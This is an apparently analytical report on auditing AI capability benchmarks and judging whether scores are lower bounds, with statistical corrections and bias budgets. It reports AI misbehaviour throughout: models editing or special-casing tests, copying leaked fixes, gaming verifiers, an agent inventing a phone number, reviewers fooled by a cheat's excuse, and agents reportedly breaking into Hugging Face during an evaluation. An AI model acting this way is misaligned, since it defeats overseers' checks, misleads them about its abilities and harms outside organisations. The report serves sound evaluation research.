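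Attackers have advantages that a test may not give the model. A test usually fixes the target, while many criminals don't care whose network they enter. In the earlier example, an attacker facing defenders had a 21% chance of breaking in. If the same attacker can try ten similar but unconnected targets, with no consequences for getting caught, the chance of entering at least one is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90%. Attackers can also look for targets with weaker defences than the one in the test.

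People can help a model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs, rate limits, and awkward buttons. An agent that stops at one of these fails the benchmark task, but an attacker using the agent would solve a CAPTCHA by hand in a few seconds.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend open-world evaluations, which are long tasks in realistic settings. People may step in during the task, and they closely study what the agent did afterwards. In the first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the software, writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once, avoidably, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review. The experiment cost about $1,000.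 Developing the app cost only $25, and almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

The result is evidence that an agent can complete a whole real-world task, including the forms and the waiting that a coding benchmark leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues describe such experiments as a way to find the upper bound of what agents can achieve, by which they mean performance under favourable conditions. A better set-up might still exceed it. Because they ran the experiment only once, it gives little idea of how often an agent would succeed.

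Much more alarming evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences, and breaking into it was not part of the evaluation.

The incident shows that hacking scores don't reflect only the artificial ease of the tests, since a large group of agents with OpenAI's computing resources could break into at least one real organisation. It doesn't show how often they would succeed against others, or whether one agent on an ordinary budget could do the same. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases in which agents allegedly escaped their test environments. That count doesn't give a success rate, because calculating one would also require the number of runs in which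 agents could have escaped. Leaving a test environment is also different from breaking into someone else's network.

### Which floors carry over

If a model succeeded in the real world, as in the App Store and at Hugging Face, the existence claim holds there. A genuine success in a simulation supports the claim only for targets that resemble the simulation. For example, Sol's attacks on a simulated company network are evidence about small, weakly defended networks, but not about networks with alert security teams.

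Without further evidence, a percentage score on a test is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the real success rate. Defenders and mistakes with serious consequences lower the real rate, while a free choice of targets raises it, and the net effect depends on the attacker. Time horizons have the same weakness, and the estimates of human hours they rely on are also uncertain. A score on written biology questions can be a lower bound on what the model knows, but not on what a novice will achieve with its help.

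An evaluator can estimate a real-world success rate by running a smaller set of realistic tasks. The tasks should match the conditions an attacker would face, including active defenders and a limit on retries, and experts should judge the outcome. Suppose a model solves 40% of a large benchmark but only 5 of 20 realistic tasks. If those 20 are a fair sample of the real work, the 95% lower confidence limit on the real-world success rate is about 10%. The evaluator can then report that figure, rather than the benchmark's 40%, as the real-world floor.

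## Auditing the test and correcting for false successes

To call a score a lower bound, an evaluator needs only an upper limit on how many successes were false, not an exact count. If at most 5% were false, the evaluator can count 95% of the successes and report the resulting lower score. The evaluator finds this limit by auditing the tasks, the grader and the transcripts of what the model did.

### Checks on the tasks and the grader

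The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passed tasks that ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the grader accepts any response that leaves the booking records unchanged. The evaluator can't simply subtract 38 points from every score, because a capable agent may refuse these requests for the right reason. It is better to drop the tasks or make the agent explain its refusal.

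The next check uses tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) ran the experiment that CAISI describes, changing the software tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions. If the instructions called for a function that returns 4, for example, the changed test might expect 5. The prompts told models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench Verified when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

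Cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest one. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but it also lowered honest performance. An evaluator therefore has to measure the rate in their own test, by including impossible tasks with the same prompts and tools as the other tasks, rather than rely on a published rate.

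Impossible tasks need checking too. Zhong and colleagues ran both the original, correct fix and an empty fix against each changed SWE-bench test and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong value and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

Running a reference solution, which is known to be correct, detects errors that cause false failures. If the grader rejects the solution, the task lowers every model's score. In the OSWorld benchmark, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser no longer worked because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

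The evaluator should also give the grader wrong solutions that resemble correct ones. The grader accepted such solutions in CVE-Bench, the hacking test in which CAISI found that models could get credit by overwhelming the server. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but did not check whether the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5 points.

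Researchers found a second flaw in CVE-Bench because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server directly. Blocking direct access lowered their success rate by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues turned these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed graders. The table shows some of the largest errors, including the one in CVE-Bench, which they examined separately.

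| Benchmark | Flaw | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing could count as success | Up to 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known flaws) | The grader looked for a command, not its effect | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The grader tried too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
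| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed | 28 points too low |

The first two figures show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, which may be far more than any real model gained. An agent that overwrites the SWE-Lancer tests can score 100% without doing any of the jobs, but a model that never tries this gets no benefit. To find out how much a flaw raised a particular model's score, the evaluator has to look at what that model did.

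### Fresh tasks and transcript review

None of these checks reliably reveals whether a model remembered an answer. The evaluator can test for this by writing new tasks of the same kind, keeping them private and comparing the model's scores on the old and new tasks. A lower score on the new tasks might only mean that they are harder. An older model, trained before anyone published the original tasks, can serve as a control. If its score falls by the same amount, the new tasks are probably harder.

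OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports signs that models had remembered answers to the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. These results show that answers had leaked, but they do not establish how many points the leaks added to the models' scores.

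Blocking access to the answers and rerunning the test gives a better estimate of how much false successes inflate the score. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes rather than working it out. When Cursor removed the software's edit history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the vendor blog Hyrax (2026).

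These figures give a rough estimate of how many of the retrieved fixes the model could have produced honestly. The retrieved fixes account for 63% of 87.1, or about 55 points. Counting them all as failures would leave a score of 32%. Since the model scored 73% without access to the answers, it apparently solved tasks worth about 41 of those 55 points honestly, or three quarters. On this test, counting detected cheats as failures would give a lower bound even if the evaluator missed many of them. The model may still have remembered some fixes from training, in which case three quarters is too high.

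Reviewing transcripts and finished work takes longer, but it can reveal false successes that nobody anticipated. Reviewers first need to know what counts as a success. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others were only badly written.

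If the test is meant to measure the ability to write code that a project would accept, all the rejected changes are false successes. If it is meant to measure the ability to fix the bug, badly written code that works counts as a success. The second standard is usually right for a hacking test, because untidy attack code can do as much damage as tidy code.

METR also tested the maintainers who served as its reviewers by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. This corrects for maintainers who reject good work, but not for any who accept bad work.

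### Planted cheats

Reviewers who find no cheating may have missed it. To measure how much they miss, the evaluator can mix transcripts of known cheats into the ones under review and count how many the reviewers find. Zhong and colleagues knew which transcripts contained cheating, because every pass on an impossible task was a cheat. They gave these transcripts to two AI models to review, and the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the programming puzzles. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

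Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to stop using some outdated setting names, but the altered test required one of the old names to take priority. It wrote code that passed and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared AI reviewers with human ones on programming puzzles in *EvilGenie* and reached a more favourable conclusion. The AI reviewers were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little. This is consistent with the high detection rates on puzzles in ImpossibleBench. But long hacking exercises are probably more like the SWE-bench tasks, so evaluators should not assume that AI reviewers will catch 90% of the cheating in them.

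### The correction

To correct a score for grading errors, the evaluator needs three numbers. Let *p* be the observed success rate. Let *s* be the share of genuine successes that the grader counts, and *f* the false-success rate, meaning the share of all other attempts that the grader wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *r*, then

*p* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

The first term is the genuine successes that the grader counted, and the second is the false ones. Solving for *r* gives

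*r* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this formula to correct disease rates from imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the observed rate is 40%, the false-success rate is 10%, and the grader counts 95% of genuine successes. The true rate is then

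(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.35

The evaluator may not know *s*, but it can't be more than 1. A higher *s* makes the denominator larger and the result smaller, so setting it to 1 gives the lowest true rate that is consistent with *p* and *f*:

(0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33

To set a lower bound, an evaluator therefore needs an upper limit on *f* but no information about *s*. But to call the uncorrected 40% a lower bound, the evaluator has to show that the grader rejects enough good work to offset the bad work it accepts.

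Whether it does depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw score tends to be too high whenever the true rate is below

*f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

In the example this is 0.10 / 0.15, or 67%. If the true rate were 90%, the same grader would report about 87%, which is too low. But if the true rate were 5%, it would report about 14%, nearly three times too high. False successes therefore matter most on hard tests, where the model usually fails and the grader has many chances to pass a failure by mistake.

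A low rate can be very uncertain after correction for false positives. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a rate of zero. Most of the uncertainty came from estimating the false-positive rate from only 32 uninfected people. An evaluator who reports a 5% success rate on a dangerous task would need to test the grader on many more than 32 failed attempts.

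The false-success rate is easy to confuse with the share of recorded successes that are false. In the example with a floor of 33%, two thirds of the attempts are not genuine successes. The grader wrongly counts 10% of them, which is 6.7% of all attempts but a sixth of the recorded successes. Planted impossible tasks provide an estimate of *f*, whereas a review of successes provides an estimate of the sixth. If *w* is the share of recorded successes that are false, the floor is

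*p* × (1 − *w*)

Here that is 0.40 × 5/6, which is again 0.33.

The formula can also show that an error rate comes from the wrong setting. If an evaluator used GPT-5's cheating rate of 54% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks as the false-success rate for a test with a score of 40%, the corrected rate would be negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result means the error rate could not have produced the observed score, so the evaluator shouldn't use that error rate.

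### A worked audit

Suppose the grader records 400 successes in 1,000 attempts, and reviewers read a random 60 of the 400 and find no false ones. Some of the other 340 could still be false. If a share *w* of the 400 were false, the chance of drawing 60 genuine ones would be about (1 − *w*)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when *w* is about 3/60, or 5%, which matches the rule for a model that fails every attempt.

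Up to 20 of the 400 successes may therefore be false. The remaining 380 support a floor of 38%.

This assumes the reviewers would have recognised any cheat they saw. If they catch only 70%, the 5% limit applies only to cheats they would have caught, and the limit for all cheats is 5% / 0.7, or about 7%. The floor is then about 37%.

The 70% detection rate is itself an estimate. If it came from reviewers finding 14 of 20 planted cheats, its 95% lower confidence limit is 49%. Using 49% instead lowers the floor to about 36%.

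The floor has to allow for the upper limit on the false-success rate, so finding a few false successes lowers it by more than the best estimate alone would. If 3 of the 60 successes had been false, the best estimate of that rate would be 5%, but the upper limit would be about 12%. The floor would then be 35%, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

The evaluator can check the result by planting 60 impossible tasks. If the model passes none of them, *f* is at most about 5%, and the floor is (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 37%. This assumes that the model cheats at least as often on real tasks it can't solve as on the planted ones. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so the planted tasks should be about as difficult as the ones the model fails.

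These floors describe the 1,000 attempts. To generalise to other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator also has to allow for chance in which tasks were in the test. With two sources of chance, the tasks and the transcripts, the evaluator can keep the total risk of error at 5% by allowing 2.5% for each. The limit on false successes then rises to 8.5% with reviewers who catch 70%, which leaves a genuine success rate of 36.6%. If the 1,000 attempts were at 1,000 different tasks, the allowance for the choice of tasks is

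1.96 × √(0.366 × 0.634 / 1,000) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, and the floor is 34%.

The allowance can be much larger if the 1,000 attempts are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. A model that solves a task once often solves it again, so in the worst case the 1,000 attempts carry no more information than 100 attempts would, and the allowance is more than 9 points.

| What the floor allows for | Floor |
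|---|---|
| Nothing (the raw score) | 40% |
| False successes among the transcripts nobody read | 38% |
| Also, reviewers who catch only 70% of cheats | 37% |
| Also, the choice of tasks, with 1,000 different tasks | 34% |
| The same, with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each | 27% |

In the last row, the small number of tasks lowers the floor far more than the possible cheating does. Reading all 400 transcripts would raise that floor by only about 3 points, so the evaluator would do better to write more tasks.

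The 60 transcripts have to be a random sample. Many evaluators have people read the transcripts that software flags as suspicious. This is a good way to find cheats, but it puts no upper bound on the number among the unflagged transcripts, so the evaluator needs to sample some of those as well.

### Audits that look only at failures

Even a thorough audit can give a false impression of the direction of the errors if the auditors select tasks based on whether models failed them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The grader works properly on 80, rejects every answer on 10, and accepts every answer on the other 10. The model can actually solve half of the tasks in each group.

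| Grader | Tasks | Really solved | Recorded as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Too strict | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Too lax | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The score of 50% is correct. But auditors who examine only the 50 failures will find all ten strict graders, five wrongly rejected solutions and no false successes. They will conclude that the true rate is at least 55% and that the score is therefore a lower bound. Auditors who examine only the successes will find five false ones and conclude that the true rate is at most 45%.

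OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI selected because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

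Nearly all of these flaws make scores too low, which is expected because OpenAI audited problems that o3 did not solve reliably. The audit explains well why models were still failing, which is what OpenAI wanted to know. The 82 flawed problems it found are 59.4% of those audited, but only 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit doesn't show that scores on the benchmark are too low overall, because the auditors did not look for lax tests among the problems that o3 solved reliably.

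METR's study of the same benchmark started from successes and gave the opposite impression. The models' scores were on average about 24 points higher than the share of changes that maintainers would accept. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. The sample is small, so the true share of such problems could be as high as 16%. That is still far below 59.4%, partly because a model that fails a flawed test may also have written bad code.

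OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which looked for errors in both directions. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

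The two methods differed most on lax tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on AI agents alone might have underestimated the upward error by more than half. Even the engineers may have undercounted, since they saw only flagged tasks and the filter that flagged them relied partly on records of failures.

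The scores are evidence that models were passing broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 65.9% on sound tasks alone, so the best models must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 14% of the benchmark. With the lower estimate of 27.4%, the minimum is about 8%. Some of those passes may be genuine, but others could come from lax tests or from answers that the model looked up or remembered.

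The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks would make scores too low, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

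To estimate how often the test wrongly accepts or rejects solutions, auditors should randomly sample successes and failures separately and report how many of each they read. If they only need a lower bound, they can read only the successes, because wrongly rejected solutions can't make the bound too high.

### What carries over to the next model

An audit of one model's successes is weak evidence about another's, partly because models cheat in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that more than 79% of the Claude models' cheats involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that detected a particular test, or objects that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared them with. A check for edited test files would catch most of the Claude models' cheating but miss much of GPT-5's.

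An AI grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI models grade exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large graded the biology answers, the difference *s* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this difference, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the observed score changes the corrected rate by about 11 points. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both models' scores, one of the biology comparisons ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

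A change to the set-up can also make an audit outdated. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes faults that CAIS found and fixed in the software it used to run the benchmark. Changes meant to improve elicitation need particular care. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%. But the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%, so some of the 3-point gain may have been false.

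Even careful auditors miss errors. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept only 500. The 82 flawed problems it found in 2026 had all passed that review.

If the tasks and the grader stay the same, the results for the do-nothing agent and the reference solutions remain valid for a new model. The evaluator has to repeat the transcript review, the planted impossible tasks and the search for remembered answers, because their results depend on how the new model behaves and what it saw in training. Outsiders can't run any of these checks on an unpublished test, such as OpenAI's 60 questions on tacit knowledge. They have to rely on the developer to report how many successes the reviewers read, how many were false, and how many planted cheats the reviewers missed.

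## Adding up the errors to find the sign of the total

Few evaluators can find and subtract every false success, since some leaked answers leave no trace in a transcript. Some evaluators also keep a small token budget on purpose so that they can compare models over time. Unless they have removed every false success, evaluators can call a score a lower bound only if they show that the remaining upward errors are no larger than the remaining downward ones.

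A bias budget is a table for adding up systematic errors. It lists each known error with its direction, its size in percentage points, the evidence for that size and any other errors it depends on. Measurement scientists and epidemiologists have done similar sums for decades, and both have found ways the sums can go wrong.

### Known bias in measurement science

Laboratories around the world follow JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. JCGM is a joint committee of international standards bodies. Under the guide, a laboratory corrects its result for a known bias and then reports how uncertain the correction is. If a scale reads between 2 and 4 grams too high, the user subtracts 3 grams and states that the correction could be off by up to 1 gram either way.

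Correcting every reading is sometimes impractical, for example in a factory that measures thousands of parts. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, recommend that the user then states the bias with its sign and makes the interval lopsided. If an instrument reads δ too high and the ordinary uncertainty is *U*, the interval around a reading *y* runs from

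*y* − (*U* + δ) to *y* + (*U* − δ)

If either bracket is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose a model scores 50%, the ordinary uncertainty is 10 points, and the evaluator knows that leaked answers raised the score by 10 points. Subtracting the bias shifts the interval from 40–60% to 30–50%. Some practitioners instead treat the bias as another random error and combine the two as √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, which gives an interval of 36–64%. Phillips and colleagues calculated that in a case like this, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it less than 80% of the time. Half of the 36–64% interval also lies above the score, although the true value is very probably below it. A plus-or-minus figure that treats bias as random error therefore can't support a lower bound.

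Phillips and colleagues combine several biases by adding them with their signs. In one of their examples, a machine reads 4.0 micrometres too low when checked against a reference part, and heat in the factory makes it read 6.5 too high, so the net bias is 2.5 too high. An accessory then makes it read 2.0 too low, but an estimated 30% to 50% of that is already included in the 4.0. They therefore count only 60% of the accessory's bias, which leaves a net bias of 1.3 too high.

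Audits of AI evaluations can double count errors in the same way. If a model copies a published solution, one reviewer may record it as cheating and another as a leaked answer. An evaluator who adds both will overstate the upward errors and may reject a valid lower bound.

Another reason not to correct a bias, according to NIST, the US standards institute, is that the laboratory doesn't fully understand its cause or can't reproduce it. NIST recommends reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting the uncertainty instead. Evaluators often have this problem with cheating, because a model may cheat in one run of a task and not in the next.

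### "Conservative" estimates in epidemiology

Epidemiologists make a similar lower-bound claim. Suppose a study compares people who were exposed to a chemical with people who were not, but records some people's exposure wrongly. If these errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy, they usually make the exposed and unexposed groups look more alike, which shrinks the measured effect. Researchers who find an effect anyway often conclude that the true effect must be even larger.

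Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated how often this conclusion is wrong. In one simulation, exposure made a disease 1.5 times as likely. Each study had 10,000 people, half of them exposed. Of the unexposed, 1% fell ill, and the study recorded 20% of exposures wrongly. The average estimate was 1.28, too low as expected, but 19% of the simulated studies gave an estimate above 1.5. When 10% of the unexposed fell ill, giving each study about ten times as many cases, almost no studies gave an estimate above 1.5.

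The bias was downward in both simulations, but chance often outweighed it in the first. A downward bias means that the average of many repetitions is too low, but a developer publishes a single result, which can still be too high. Jurek and colleagues conclude that, unless the confidence interval is very narrow, even researchers who can argue persuasively that the net bias is downward may say only that their result is more likely to be too low than too high.

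The same mistake is easy to make in a trial of AI assistance. If some novices in the comparison group secretly used a chatbot, that would tend to shrink the measured benefit. But in a trial as small as Hong and colleagues', where only a handful of people in each group completed the core tasks, chance could easily push the estimate above the true benefit.

The downward direction also depends on the errors being independent of errors in the other variables and equally common in the groups being compared. A study may not meet these conditions. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which the errors are only approximately equally common, and the bias is no longer certain to be downward. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) warn that even the case with only two categories, exposed and unexposed, may be less simple than it seems.

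Even if the recording errors lower the estimate, other biases, such as an unrepresentative choice of participants, can raise it by more. This is the closest parallel to AI evaluations, where an evaluator can know that weak elicitation lowers scores without knowing the direction of the total error.

Jurek and colleagues recommend quantitative bias analysis, which means estimating the size of each systematic error and calculating their combined effect. Researchers who don't do this should describe their results cautiously and not claim to know the direction of the errors.

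### A bias budget for one score

Suppose a model solved 100 of 200 hacking tasks (50%) with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The evaluator wants to claim that an attacker who spends 40 million tokens per task would succeed at least 50% of the time on similar tasks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Error | Effect on the score | Size (points) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | Too low | 8–20 | Four doublings, at 2 to 5 points each |
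| Refusals | Too low | 1–3 | The model refused 6 tasks and could have solved at least 2 |
| Broken tasks | Too low | 2–5 | The grader rejects correct work on 10 tasks, of which the model could have solved at least 4 |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | 0–7 | Reviewers read 30 successes and found no cheats, but they catch only 70% |
| Leaked answers | Too high | 0–10 | Solutions to 20 of the solved tasks are online |
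| Selection | Too high | 3–6 | The evaluator reported the best of ten set-ups |

The range for the token budget assumes that each of the four doublings from 2.5 million to 40 million tokens adds a similar number of points, as in AISI's hacking tests. This evaluator extrapolated from the gains it measured with smaller increases, so the range is wide.

Reviewers found no cheats in 30 successes, but they miss 30% of cheats, so up to about 14% of the successes could be false. Half of all attempts succeeded, so false successes could make up as much as about 7 percentage points of the score.

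The upper limit for leaked answers assumes the model would have failed all 20 of those tasks without the published solutions, and the lower limit assumes it didn't use them or didn't need them. To avoid double counting, the row for cheating covers only tricks played on the grader or the test environment, and the row for leaks covers any answer the model looked up or remembered.

Selecting the best of ten equally good set-ups on 200 tasks would overstate its score by about 5.4 points if their results were independent. The bias is smaller if the set-ups tend to succeed on the same tasks.

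It would be better to repair the 10 broken tasks and rerun the 6 refusals, as JCGM and Phillips et al. would both advise. An evaluator might still leave them as they are to keep the score comparable with those of earlier models.

The simplest way to combine the rows is to take the worst case in each direction. The downward errors add up to at least 11 points and the upward errors to at most 23, so the score could be up to 12 points too high. At the other extreme, with 28 points of downward error and 3 of upward error, it would be 25 points too low. Before allowing for chance, the target quantity could be anywhere from 38% to 75%, so the evaluator can't say whether 50% is a lower bound.

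### How likely the score is to be too high

The worst case requires all six errors to be at their least favourable values at once. If the errors are independent, this is very unlikely, and the evaluator can estimate the probability that the score is too high.

When only the limits of an error are known, a common practice in measurement science is to treat every value between them as equally likely. The best estimate of each error is then the middle of its range, and its variance is the width of the range squared, divided by 12. The middle values add up to 19.5 points downward and 13 upward, so the best estimate is that the score is 6.5 points too low. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

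12 + 0.33 + 0.75 + 4.08 + 8.33 + 0.75 = 26.2

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 5.1 points. For the score to be too high, the net error has to be at least 6.5 / 5.1, or 1.27, standard deviations above its best estimate. A normal approximation gives a probability of about 10% for this, and an exact calculation with six uniform distributions gives 11%.

Either figure exceeds the 5% risk that a 95% lower limit allows, so "at least 50%" does not qualify as one, although it is probably true. The calculation also leaves out sampling error. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, and including it raises the probability that the claim is false from 10% to about 15%.

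An evaluator who trusts the ranges can follow the rule from measurement science and correct the score. The best estimate of the target quantity is then 56.5%. The combined standard deviation, including chance, is 6.2 points, so the 95% lower limit is 56.5 − 1.645 × 6.2, or about 46%. The evaluator could then claim "at least 46%" if the errors are independent.

The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. JCGM warns against treating all values as equally likely if there is reason to think values near the limits are less likely than those in the middle. One alternative is a triangular distribution, which has half the variance of a uniform one with the same limits. Using it for each error lowers the probability from systematic errors alone from 10% to about 4%. The evaluator has no data to show which shape is right, so a claim shouldn't rest on the difference between 4%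 and 10%.

### Errors that depend on each other

The errors are probably not independent, because the same change to a test can affect errors in both directions. Getting a model to try harder reduces under-elicitation, but it may also lead the model to find more shortcuts.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) measured this with logic puzzles. A model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual grader checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

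To catch these answers, Helff and colleagues gave all the trains new names and graded the same answers again. A real rule still works after the change, while a list of the old names fails. They found no shortcuts from GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Harder puzzles also produced more shortcuts. Across all models, 40 came from the easier ten of the twenty difficulty levels and 458 from the harder ten.

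The experiment covers a single kind of puzzle, and GPT-5-mini is no longer a leading model. It still shows that better elicitation and more false successes can come together. If this happens in the hacking test, the upward errors will tend to be large when the downward ones are small. Such a negative correlation makes the net error more variable:

variance of net error = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂

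Here *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the upward and downward totals, each about 3.6 points, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is −0.5, the variance rises from 26 to 39 and the probability that the score is too high rises from 10% to 15%.

The correlation could also be positive. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tasks with two to seven linked steps and found that they generally cheated more in longer chains, especially if their later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Small token budgets also lower scores most on long tasks. If the evaluator is mainly unsure how long the tasks really are, both totals may be large together, and their errors will partly cancel.

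| Correlation between upward and downward totals | Chance the score is too high, systematic errors only | Including chance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 15% | 18% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for hacking tests. The table shows how much the answer could change, and every figure in the last column is above 5%.

The gain from a larger token budget can include false successes, and extrapolation multiplies them. Suppose doubling the budget appears to add 2 points, but one of them comes from cheating. Over four doublings, the evaluator would expect a gain of 8 points when the genuine gain is 4. The smallest downward total would then be 7 points instead of 11. To prevent this, the evaluator can read the transcripts of the tasks that the model solved only with the larger budget, since those transcripts will include any cheating that added to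 the gain.

### The same budget after an audit

Better evidence about the upward errors strengthens the lower-bound claim more than a more refined calculation does. For example, the evaluator could keep the best set-up, write 200 new tasks and run the model on them once. Suppose the model solves 80 of them, or 40%.

Reviewers read all 80 successes and find no cheats. If they catch only half of all cheats, the chance that they would miss five out of five is 0.5⁵, or 3%, so the evaluator can assume that at most four remain, which add at most 2 points to the score. Six of the solved tasks resemble published ones, so leaked answers add at most 3 points. Selection adds nothing because the evaluator chose the set-up before writing the tasks.

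| Error | Range before (points) | Range after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | 0–7 | 0–2 |
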